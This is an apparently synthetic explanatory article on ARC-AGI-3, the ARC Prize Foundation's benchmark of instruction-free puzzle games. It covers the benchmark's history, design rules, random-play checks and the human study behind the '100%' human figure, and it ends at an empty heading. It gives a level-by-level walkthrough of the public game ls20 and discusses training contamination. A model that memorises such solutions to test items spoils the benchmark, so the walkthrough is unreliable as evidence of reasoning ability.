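# ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of games without instructions

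## What ARC-AGI-3 is and where it came from

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests for artificial intelligence (AI), released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The benchmark is a set of 135 puzzle games with no instructions and no stated goal. In *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation claimed that humans score 100% on the games and the most advanced AI scores 0.26%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% in the foundation's standard test setup, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in a second setup that lets a model carry its reasoning over from one move to the next.

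ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. The launch figure of 100% for humans means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game got through every level, not that everyone did. The foundation dropped games that fell short of this, according to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 0.26% for frontier AI is a score based on how many moves a model makes compared with a person, not the share of games it finished. The news site The Decoder cautioned in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that the human and machine percentages are on different scales. "Frontier AI" in the announcement refers to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In March 2026 the foundation tested four of them, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

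The foundation also promised "hundreds" of games in the announcement, but the technical report lists 135. Anyone can play 25 of these, and the foundation reserves the other 110 for testing.

The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in San Francisco, at the headquarters of the startup investor Y Combinator. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series, talked on stage with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about how to measure intelligence on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but the foundation defines it as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". On the same day, the foundation opened a contest with about $2 million in prizes for open-source programs that solve ARC-AGI-3 or its predecessor.

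### The foundation

Chollet is an AI researcher who created Keras, a popular toolkit for building neural networks. He was working at Google in June 2024 when he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, started ARC Prize as a million-dollar contest. Chollet held that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly memorise patterns in the enormous amounts of text they learn from. The two founders wanted to draw researchers back towards AGI, according to The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*. The contest became a non-profit foundation the next year, as McKay (2025) reported in *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI*. Greg Kamradt is its president, and ARC Prize lists Chollet and Knoop as co-founders and board members.

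The foundation describes itself as independent, but it works closely with the companies whose models it grades. In December 2024 it tested OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, and Kamradt joined the OpenAI broadcast that announced the model. During 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI began to report ARC-AGI results in the documents they publish with new models. Chollet and Knoop also have their own AI company, Ndea.

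### Skill, and how fast a system gains it

The idea behind the series comes from Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. AI researchers had mostly measured progress by skill, such as how well a program played Go. Chollet objected that a system with very little intelligence can be skilled if it has enough practice or enough stored answers. He proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

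Suppose two players reach the same strength at Go, one after ten million practice games and the other after two thousand. By Chollet's definition, the second player is much more intelligent, because they reached the same skill with one five-thousandth of the experience.

A familiar task mainly measures how much the test-taker has practised, so a good test needs tasks that are new to everybody. The tasks also must not reward people or programs for knowing more. To meet the second requirement, Chollet restricted the tasks to what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions that people have without schooling. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) includes among these the notion of an object, simple topology (what is inside and what is outside) and elementary arithmetic with whole numbers, and notes that children typically have them before the age of four.

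### The grid puzzles of 2019 and 2025

Chollet published his first test of this kind with the 2019 paper. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, and it is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and draw the result cell by cell, with two attempts allowed. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. In an easy puzzle, the first grids might contain closed loops of green cells and the second grids the same loops with their insides coloured yellow, so the rule would be to fill whatever a loop encloses.

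No two puzzles share a rule, and official scores come from puzzles the foundation keeps secret, so a program cannot look up the answers. People find most of the puzzles easy. Two people who tried the secret set of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out that a shape in the grid stands for something else. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with about 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The foundation tested the new puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept the ones that at least two people solved.

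### How AI came to solve them

AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The program that won the first contest, in 2020, used brute force, searching through combinations of hand-written operations for one that fit the examples. Language models did badly too. Between 2019 and 2024 their makers improved them chiefly by training larger models on more text, which raised scores on other benchmarks but did little for ARC-AGI-1. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* report argues that such models retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, so they have nothing to retrieve when a task uses a rule that isn't in the data.

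Matters changed when systems began to work on each puzzle during the test. The best entries in the 2024 contest used test-time training, in which a model keeps learning during the test from the example pairs of the puzzle it is trying to solve. Reasoning models followed at the end of that year, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in text before it answers. Given a grid puzzle, it can write down a guess at the rule, check the guess against the examples and start again if the guess fails. Chollet and colleagues print a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its solution breaks one of the puzzle's constraints and goes back to re-examine the layout. The amount of text varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it had the solution, while Gemini 3 Deep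 Think, the version built for longer reasoning, wrote 138,000.

Programmers outside the big companies then found they could get more out of a finished model by changing the software around it, which researchers call a harness. A harness feeds the model its observations, keeps its history and passes on its answers. The startup Poetiq wrote one that made Gemini 3 Pro improve its solutions over several rounds of feedback. This raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to about 31 dollars.

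Faisal reported the last score below. The others come from the foundation's own publications, including its history of the contests and the running table in its *Results*. Contest entries have to run under tight limits on computing power that don't apply to commercial models, so the two groups' scores are not directly comparable.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first contest | 20% | – |
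| 2023 | Joint winners of the ARCathon contest | 30% | – |
| 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | – | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | – | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | – | 91.25% |

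By the end of 2026, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 no longer required a frontier model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a freely available Chinese model. The entry scored 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard after running for twelve hours on four GPUs without an internet connection.

### Why the foundation turned to games

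When ARC-AGI-3 came out, The Decoder described both older benchmarks as effectively saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the top that the tests could barely tell strong systems apart. The foundation had expected to need successors. Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Until then, by this criterion, a new version is needed whenever models solve the current one. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

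The ARC Prize Foundation chose not to write harder grid puzzles because it suspected that training had prepared models for the format. The secret puzzles resembled the public ones, and a computer can check answers without human help because a grid is either right or wrong. A company can therefore have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat the process. After a few million such puzzles, a secret one is hardly new to the model, even if the model has never seen it.

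The foundation found a hint of this when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt consisted of grids of bare numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC-AGI's colour code. This is strong evidence that the model was trained on ARC-AGI data, but much weaker evidence that such training explains the scores. In its review of that year's contest, ARC Prize (2025) conceded that it could not tell whether the companies had trained on the data on purpose, or exactly how much it had helped.

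Even a completely new grid puzzle leaves much of intelligence untested. The solver gets all the evidence at once, and the goal is always to draw the missing grid. In ordinary life, people have to find out what they need to know and often have to decide what to aim for. The foundation wanted to test what it calls agentic intelligence, which it divides into exploring, building a model of how the surroundings behave, choosing a goal, and planning and carrying out a way to reach it. Grid puzzles mainly tested the model-building. In a game without instructions, a player has to do all of these, starting with pressing a key to see what moves.

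Games also suited Chollet's definition of intelligence, because moves can be counted. The answer to a grid puzzle shows whether the solver found the rule, but not how much trial and error it took. In an unfamiliar game, each move may yield some information, so the number of moves a newcomer needs is a rough measure of how efficiently they learn. The count leaves out thinking time between moves, but it works the same way for people and programs. The foundation expected it to distinguish people from programs for some time. Its staff supposed that even a model that finished a game might need far more exploration than a person. They withdrew that prediction for frontier models in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, after Astra had finished most levels in fewer moves than the typical human player.

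## How the games work and how they were made

### One turn

At the start of a turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The player makes one move, which the foundation calls an action, and a new grid appears, sometimes after a short animation. The grid then stays the same until the next action, however long the person or model takes to think. The foundation wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning, so it ruled out real-time games that reward quick reflexes.

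Each game uses some or all of seven actions. Four correspond to up, down, left and right, and a fifth does something different in each game, such as turning an object or picking it up. Some games also let the player click any cell or undo the last action. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the foundation decided to add the undo action after players of a trial version asked for a way to step back.

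Every new grid comes with a list of the available actions. If the list includes clicking, the player still has to find out which cells respond, according to ARC Prize's documentation for programmers. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) counted four possible actions per turn in a game with arrow keys and 4,096 in a game with clicks.

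The foundation tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to send its actions, but not what counts as winning. Each game is a series of levels in a fixed order, and the next level loads when the player meets the hidden condition for winning the current one. The player gets no other feedback on progress. A player who runs out of lives has to restart the level, and players cannot return to a finished level, according to *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026). The games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) notes that every attempt at a level starts from the same state.

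### ls20, level by level

One of the first games the foundation published is called ls20. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) studied it in *Guessing Without Momentum* by re-running recorded games on its original code. Seven of the recordings came from people in workshops at Leibniz University Hannover and four from the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Workshop participants who finished all seven levels took between 405 and 1,111 actions.

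A newcomer to ls20 sees what looks like a maze from above, with a few small coloured objects in it. There is also a bar, a figure in the lower left corner of the screen and another figure in the maze. People understand much of this without trying. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, wrote a program to play the trial version and had to tell it that a row of dots counted the remaining steps. When Sawtell-Rickson showed ChatGPT a picture of the game, it guessed that the dots might be a progress bar, but mistook three small red squares for the buttons that close and minimise a window. The squares probably count the player's three lives.

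The table lists what each level adds. The last column gives the human baseline, the number of actions against which the foundation scores an AI system on that level.

| Level | What is new | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A corner figure, a goal with a figure of its own, a tile that turns the corner figure, a bar of remaining moves, a sign that lights up when the figures match | 22 |
| 2 | Two tiles that refill the bar; each action costs twice as much; no sign | 123 |
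| 3 | A tile that changes the corner figure's colour; two strips that throw the player to the next wall | 73 |
| 4 | A tile that changes the corner figure's shape | 84 |
| 5 | A changing tile that travels along a track | 96 |
| 6 | Two goals; all three changing tiles travel | 192 |
| 7 | Fog over everything more than twenty cells away | 186 |

On level 1, a new player presses an arrow key to see what moves. This is exploration, the first of the four abilities the foundation wants to test. Eventually the player steps on a white plus. The figure in the corner turns, and white frames light up around it and the figure in the maze. The player infers from the frames that the two figures belong together and walks to the one in the maze, and level 2 loads. Six people completed level 1 in 13 to 39 actions.

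The player also has to guess what to aim for, which the foundation calls goal-setting. People tend to find this so easy that they don't notice doing it. In the podcast episode *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (Machine Learning Street Talk, 2026), members of the AI lab Tufa Labs recalled that their programs often treated emptying the bar as the goal of the game.

A player can finish level 1 without understanding it. One theory is that the plus turns the corner figure and the goal opens when the two figures match. Another is that the plus is an item the player must collect to open the goal. Under either theory, walking to the goal after stepping on the plus should work. In one recorded game, the model treated the plus as an item it had collected, went straight to the goal and corrected the mistake only later. In nine of eighteen human recordings, the player turned the figure again before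 going to the goal, usually by stepping off the plus and straight back on. This undid the match and took extra actions, but it showed what the plus does. Aioanei and colleagues think this behaviour may reflect a drive to understand, but acknowledge that the recordings cannot establish motive.

The foundation calls this part modelling, or working out rules that predict what will happen next. Level 2 tests the player's rules. The figure now needs three turns, and no sign lights up when it matches, so someone who still thinks the plus is an item will arrive at a goal that doesn't open. The fastest of the six people took 45 actions and the slowest took 475. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a similar case in wa30, another public game, where a program finished the first level on the theory that it could push boxes, then failed the second by relying on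 the same theory.

Level 2 also requires planning. Each action uses up twice as much of the bar, so the player may need a route that passes a refill tile. On level 3 the goal's figure has a different colour. Colour has not mattered before, and the player has to work out that it must now match too. All seven people went to the colour tile before the turning tile. In three of its four games, the model first walked to the goal with the wrong colour and lost a life. The strips that throw the player across the maze can also spoil a plan halfway through, and the foundation counts recovering from such surprises as part of planning and execution.

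By level 4 the corner figure can have any of six shapes, four colours and four orientations, which makes 96 combinations. The level requires changing the colour three times and the shape once. The six people who finished the game made exactly those changes, so they had evidently stopped experimenting and were carrying out a plan.

The travelling tile on level 5 moves only when the player acts, so a player can count ahead and meet it at the right place. Four of the six people finished the level in 49 to 59 actions, while the other two needed 98 and 144. Level 6 combines everything from the earlier levels and adds a second goal. On level 7, fog forces the player to remember parts of the maze that are no longer in view.

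In practice the four abilities overlap, since every level brings something new to explore, so it is hard to attribute a failure to just one of them. For example, a player who reaches the goal with the wrong colour may have missed the colour tile, misunderstood it or forgotten about it, and the screen looks the same in each case.

Some games have nothing to steer. In ft09, the player changes the colours of tiles, and small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it, according to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026). In vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until each reaches the right height.

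### The game studio and its rules

The foundation hired eleven game developers to make the games, according to its president, Greg Kamradt, in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. They began with Unity, a widely used program for building video games, but found it too slow for simple pixel games and wrote their own engine in Python. They wanted it to run at 1,000 frames per second or more. At 1,000, an automatic test can play a million actions in about 17 minutes.

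A game started as a half-page description, which the whole team criticised. The developer then built a prototype for colleagues to try. Next, people who had never seen the game played it, and if too few of them could finish, it went back to the developer. The foundation tested 414 candidate games on people in this way, about three for every game now in the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* describes inventing new games, rather than programming them, as often the hardest part of the work.

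The developers could build only on core knowledge, which for the games means that objects persist and bump into each other, that shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides, that things may fall or bounce, and that some objects act with a purpose. They could not use letters, numbers, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". The foundation names the games with four-character codes and does not publish the longer working titles, because a title could reveal what a game is about. Machine Learning Street Talk calls ls20 "the Locksmith game", which gives away a good part of the solution.

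These rules exclude what people learn at school, but not experience with video games. A bar that runs down, a set of lives and a series of levels are conventions of such games, so "core knowledge only" describes the puzzles better than the screen around them. A person who has never played a video game would have to work these conventions out, whereas a language model's training text describes them. Members of Tufa Labs made a similar point about mazes, which even small language models recognise although no newborn does.

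Each game must contain several mechanics, because the foundation considers it a design fault to only scale up a single mechanic. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial, and later levels should be hard because they combine what the player has already learned. Every game has at least six levels. The public games have between six and ten each, and 183 in total by the count in *Schema* (2026). A person should be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes, and most games take only a few minutes.

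The foundation also required every game to be new, both in relation to existing video games and in relation to the rest of the set. To compare two of its own games, it looked at the programs that solve them. Suppose that solving game A takes a program of 200 lines, and solving game B takes another 200. If a single program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both, the games are probably too similar. In general, with L for the length of a program, a pair fails the test if

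L(A and B together) ≤ ½ × [L(A) + L(B)].

Rules that two games share need to be written only once, so a short joint program is a sign of overlap. But the limit is lenient. If two 200-line programs have 160 lines in common, the joint program needs 240 lines, which is only 40% shorter than 400, so the pair passes. Overlap is even harder to detect when the programs differ in length. If game A needs 300 lines and game B needs 100, the pair would fail only if the joint program fit into 200 lines, fewer than game A needs by itself. The test can find near-copies, but two games that pass it may still share most of their rules.

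### Checks against lucky play

Programs could beat some games in the 2025 trial version without any reasoning, a weakness the foundation needed to fix. Rudakov and colleagues entered a program that did no learning. It kept a map of every screen it had reached and always headed for the nearest action it hadn't tried. In later runs of up to eight hours, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. Tufa Labs built another program that learned which clicks changed the picture and stopped making the others. Tufa Labs found that this method no longer works in the final games, because even a useless click moves the on-screen bar and so changes the picture.

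The foundation set up automatic checks for the final games. In one check, a program plays at random for up to 50,000 actions to make sure that no level is beaten by accident. In a longer check, it plays for 1,000,000 actions and must not beat any level after the tutorial. Another run of 1,000,000 actions covers all levels to find crashes and other faults.

The foundation also draws a map of each level as a graph, in which every point is a possible state of the game and every line is an action leading from one state to another. If two sequences of actions end in the same state, they meet at the same point. A complete graph allows an exact calculation of how often random play will win. From a state s with n available actions, leading to states s₁ to sₙ, the chance is the average of the chances from those states:

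P(s) = [P(s₁) + … + P(sₙ)] / n,

where P is 1 for a finished level and 0 for a lost game. Some levels have too many states to map in full, and for those the foundation calculates upper and lower bounds.

The foundation generally accepts a level only if random play solves it no more than once in 10,000 attempts, but it allows a higher rate for opening levels, which show the player how the game works. In the foundation's own example, the first level of ls20, random play has a chance of exactly 1 in 355, about 28 times the limit. Level 2 is harder to solve by chance because the player must turn the figure three times and then stop at the right place.

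Passing these checks means only that random play won't win. In a game with clicks, even a trivial level can pass. If a level required just two clicks in the right order, each on one particular cell, random play would find them about once in 17 million tries. A program that searches systematically does much better than a random one, as the map-keeping program showed. The foundation relies on the scoring to deal with such searches, since they use far more actions than a person would.

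### Three sets of games

Besides the 25 public games, there are two secret sets of 55 games each. The semi-private games are for testing commercial models. These models run on their makers' computers, so there is a small risk that a company could record the games as its model plays. Results on the fully private games decide the foundation's competition. Entrants submit their code and the foundation's side runs it, so the games never leave the foundation's control.

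ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, because the foundation expected researchers to train their programs on the public puzzles. In ARC-AGI-3 most of the games are private, and the public ones are meant to show people what the benchmark is like. The foundation chose public games that are clear, fun and easier than the rest, both for people and for AI. It also made sure that they don't cover the full range of mechanics in the private games. After its experience with the grid puzzles, it wanted to prevent companies from using the public games to train a model for the private ones.

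Results from July 2026 fit this description. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. Part of the difference could also come from the model's familiarity with the public games, which are online along with many recordings of them. In either case, a score on the public games is weak evidence of how a system would do on the other 110. The foundation demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by repeating the recorded actions of human players.

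Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the hidden games follow the design rules, or how much harder they are than the public ones. Nearly everything that independent studies have found about ARC-AGI-3, including the details of ls20 above, comes from the public games, which are easier and less varied.

### What the games leave out

Replaying old actions works only because the games are deterministic. This also makes them easier to learn than most things outside a computer. A player who steps on the white plus once has seen what it will always do in that situation. A doctor who gives one patient a drug learns much less, because another patient may react differently. Rudakov and colleagues acknowledge that their program would fail in a world with chance events or hidden information. Luck can still affect a newcomer to the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance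 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a level where players had to choose early, before they could know which option was better, and a wrong guess put the shortest solution out of reach.

The games are also closed, in that a player knows from the start that a solution exists, that a handful of actions is enough to reach it, and that failing only means having to restart. With real problems, people often don't know whether there is a solution or whether they are looking in the right place.

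The foundation's idea of goal-setting is also broader than what the games require. The foundation describes an agent that decides what to aim for out of its own "intrinsic drive", but in ls20 the developers have already decided what counts as winning, and the player only has to guess it. Aioanei and colleagues suggest a more open-ended test, in which learners could ask their own questions and, even after reaching the goal, return to something they hadn't understood.

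Finally, the games leave out learning from others. People learn most skills with help from a teacher, a manual or an experienced friend, and they build on what they learned earlier. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has no such help, and the novelty rule limits how much learning carries over from one game to the next.

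## What the human study measured

The claim that people can learn these games without help is based on tests the foundation ran in San Francisco while its developers were still making the games. More than 1,200 people had already played the 2025 trial version online, but the foundation decided not to use their results for scoring because it couldn't tell whether someone had played a game anonymously before logging in. To make sure participants were seeing each game for the first time, it announced a controlled study with more than 200 people, and it eventually tested more than twice that many.

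### The test sessions

The sessions took place at a testing centre on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation had tested hundreds of people at once, then waited two or three months before the next round. With small, frequent sessions, the game developers found out much sooner whether a new game worked.

A session lasted 90 minutes. Participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. According to ARC Prize, the organisers never mentioned the foundation or AI testing. They gave participants the same short prompt that the models get and told them which actions were available.

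Each person had one attempt per game but could restart the current level at any time. They were due to wrap up after 20 minutes, and the attempt ended at 30 minutes. The bonus depended only on finishing, not on the number of actions, though some people restarted a level they had already worked out to solve it more efficiently. The foundation counted everyone's actions and uses the counts to set the human baseline for scoring AI systems.

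*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, totaling 427.9 hours of play. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The median was 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones, so people who failed usually gave up long before the time limit.

The foundation's April 2026 post about the human data gives the number of participants as 458. Neither document explains the difference of 28 people. The foundation excluded the sessions of a few participants who rushed through the games and often abandoned the harder ones for easier ones. The lower figure may be the count without them, but that is a guess.

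The technical report says participants completed about nine games per session, but 2,893 attempts by 486 people is only about six each. The definition of an attempt may explain some of the difference, because a play session counted only if it involved more than 30 actions and lasted less than 30 minutes. Somebody who opened a game, pressed a few keys and moved on would therefore not be recorded as having failed it.

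### What "humans score 100%" means

The 100% means only that at least two people finished all the levels of each game on their first attempt. Those two people could differ from game to game, and nobody played the whole benchmark. At 8.1 minutes per game, finishing all 135 would take about 18 hours, or a dozen sessions.

The typical participant did much worse. The foundation has released recordings of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35 and two of 12 finished sp80. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

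One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the attempts and 15 of the finishes. Without it the completion rate is 45%.

The table shows eight of the public games. The last column describes the players who did not finish.

| Game | Levels | Attempts | Finished | How far the others got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | – |
| cd82 | 6 | 11 | 8 | At most two levels |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 | At most four levels |
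| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 | Two completed five levels, the rest at most two |
| lf52 | 10 | 11 | 4 | Four completed nine levels, the rest at most one |
| ka59 | 7 | 10 | 3 | Two completed five or six levels, the rest at most one |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | Three completed four or five levels, the rest at most two |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | Four completed eight levels, the rest at most seven |

A player who did not finish a game may have understood little of it or completed most of its levels. On ka59, half of the players completed one level at most, so they had probably not understood the game. On bp35, where gravity can pull upwards and a click removes the green supports, most players understood enough to complete at least six of the nine levels. According to the technical report, players completed 1,614 levels in the public games, nearly two thirds of the number they would have completed if everyone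 had finished.

The 42% is also an imprecise measure of ability. Leaving out very short attempts and low-effort sessions raises it. The time limit and the bonus lower it, because a player who is stuck on one game can earn more by moving on to an easier one. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* made this criticism of the previous benchmark, which also combined 90-minute sessions with $5 per solved task. The short median duration of failed attempts suggests that many people did move on early.

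The setting probably mattered too. In August 2025 the foundation reported that most people beat the games in the trial version, three of which were public: ls20, ft09 and vc33. In the test centre, only 16 of 33 attempts at these three games were successful. The online players had sought the games out, and some may have played them before. The games may also have changed in the meantime.

The foundation's table of attempts and completions covers only the public games. The completion rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower than 42%, because the foundation made the 110 private games harder.

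### Why the figure had to be 100%

If fewer than two people finished a candidate game, staff looked at the level where most players had dropped out and watched recordings to see what had confused them. The developer then revised the game, or the foundation left it out of the benchmark.

This procedure gives humans a score of 100% however good they are at such games. If people could finish only a third of the studio's games, the studio would keep that third, and the human score would still be 100%. The foundation kept 135 of its 414 candidates, but the technical report doesn't break down why the foundation dropped the other 279. Some may have been too similar to other games, or too easy to win by random play.

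The online commenter momom2 described the comparison between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI as "basically p-hacking", which means trying many analyses and reporting the ones that give the desired result. The criticism is fair in that the 100% doesn't show how well people usually do. But p-hacking normally depends on readers not knowing what was left out, and the foundation states its selection rule openly.

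Selection also can't make an impossible game solvable, because two people still had to finish each game the first time they saw it. They probably didn't do so by luck, since the foundation had checked that random play almost never gets past the opening levels.

A bigger weakness of the rule is that it lets in some games that very few people can finish. Suppose that one person in ten can finish a certain game, and ten people try it. The chance that at least two of them succeed is

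1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26.

Such a game would pass about a quarter of the time. If only one person in twenty could finish it, it would still pass about 9% of the time. A game that fails and is revised and retested gets a second chance to pass by luck, even if the revision hasn't made it easier. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* raised the same problem with ARC-AGI-2, for which the foundation also required two solvers out of nine or ten.

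This kind of luck also slightly inflates the completion rates, because a hard game stays in the benchmark if its panel is lucky and is otherwise removed or sent back for changes. The panels are also so small that the rate for any single game is very uncertain. Two finishes out of 14 on bp35 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 40%, and even the perfect record on r11l is consistent with a true rate of about 70%.

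The earlier benchmarks had a similar gap between what at least one person could solve and what people solved on average. *H-ARC* (2024) tested crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, on the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Of these, 790 were solved by at least one person within three attempts, but average scores were 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the evaluation puzzles. For the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimated an average score of 53% or lower, because about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it.

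The headline human figure also changed meaning after ARC-AGI-1. The 98% listed for ARC-AGI-1 was the score of one person who had attempted all 100 secret puzzles. The 100% listed for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 describes the puzzles and games rather than one person's score, and no one is known to have achieved it.

### Who the players were

The participants were people in one city who had agreed to spend 90 minutes at a testing centre for pay. *ARC-AGI-3* responds to doubts about such a sample by saying that they were members of the general public from a range of professions and the foundation did not select them for any special skill or training. The April post adds that they varied in education, income and age.

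The foundation doesn't claim that the sample was representative. Its post describes "a controlled study" near the beginning and "a small uncontrolled panel" near the end. Both descriptions are accurate, because the foundation controlled conditions such as the time limit and the single attempt but did not try to match the participants to any wider population.

Two ordinary people, wherever they live, are enough to show that people can finish a game, but the foundation would need a representative sample to show how well people in general do. San Franciscans who volunteer for paid testing may be more used to computers or have more free time than most people, and the published data don't allow anyone to correct for this.

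The crowd-worker study of ARC-AGI-1 had 1,729 participants, more than ARC Prize's own research, which ARC Prize describes as the largest formal study of human performance on ARC-AGI.

An independent study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), has since tested people from outside the San Francisco panel. The researchers recruited paid participants through Prolific, a recruitment website for research studies. Participants played on their own computers and said aloud what they were thinking, and the researchers recorded their voices and actions. Each person was assigned three games, with up to 60 minutes for each and extra pay for extra time, so they had less reason than the San Francisco participants to abandon a hard game.

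The study produced 144 complete runs by 64 people, covering all 25 public games. This is good evidence that people other than the foundation's participants can finish these games, although the games had been online for months by the time the study appeared. The study doesn't provide a second completion rate, because participants first had to beat a practice game within ten minutes, those who gave up on a game couldn't continue to the next one, and the researchers analysed only the games that people finished.

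### What people brought to the games

"No prior training" means that the participants hadn't trained on these particular games, but the recordings show that some of them drew on other video games. In 37 of the 144 runs, participants compared something in the game to something they knew from elsewhere. One person playing bp35 took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't behave like one.

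Even the people who finished were confused much of the time. Liu and colleagues counted 79 occasions when a participant said they didn't understand a rule and had no explanation for it, and 57 when they hadn't worked out the goal of a level. Players made 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal or intermediate step, and recovered from 916 of them. These counts are approximate, because a language model did most of the labelling and the researchers checked samples of it.

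Of the actions that participants took at least partly to gain information, 49% tested a specific guess, and about 41% were attempts to see what would happen in an unfamiliar situation, without a theory. In the game lf52, for example, a participant said they didn't know what some new purple objects were, then clicked on them and tried jumping a green object over them.

People could also make progress with a rough idea of a rule. In half of the runs, participants described some part of the game without details such as exact timing or distance. One player of tu93 noticed that an enemy followed their path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how many moves behind it was.

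The foundation's own recordings show none of this, since they contain actions and their results but not the players' reasons. Someone who pushes the same object five times may be testing a theory, carrying out a plan or repeating a mistake.

### The missing score for one person

The released files also don't identify participants consistently from one game to the next, so researchers can't add up one person's results across games or find out whether a few strong players account for a large share of the 145 finishes. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, ran into this problem when they compared AI systems with the human players.

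Lehmann and colleagues worked around this by ranking an AI system against the human recordings of each game separately. They ranked players by the number of levels completed and broke ties in favor of the player who had used fewer actions. They then averaged the system's ranks over the 25 games. They point out that this average doesn't show where the system would stand among people who had each played all the games.

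The foundation's reference figures also combine results from different people. Its "best first-run playthrough" takes the lowest number of actions anyone needed on each level, even if a different person set each record. The human baseline is also calculated separately for each level, using only the players who completed it.

The study does not establish what an ordinary person would score under the rules that apply to AI. Momom2, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, very roughly estimated the average at between 40% and 80% from graphs in the technical report. At launch, even the low end was far above the models' scores, which were all below 1%. The uncertainty became important once models improved. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, close to the top of momom2's range, on secret games that the foundation considers harder for people than the public ones.

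The technical report concludes that humans "reliably solve" the games within limits on time and actions. The public data support the weaker claim that some untrained people can finish each game and that somewhat fewer than half of attempts succeed. To compare an ordinary person with a model, the foundation would have to give the same people a random selection of the secret games, with enough time and no reward for skipping the hard ones, and publish each person's total.

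## How the score is calculated and disputed

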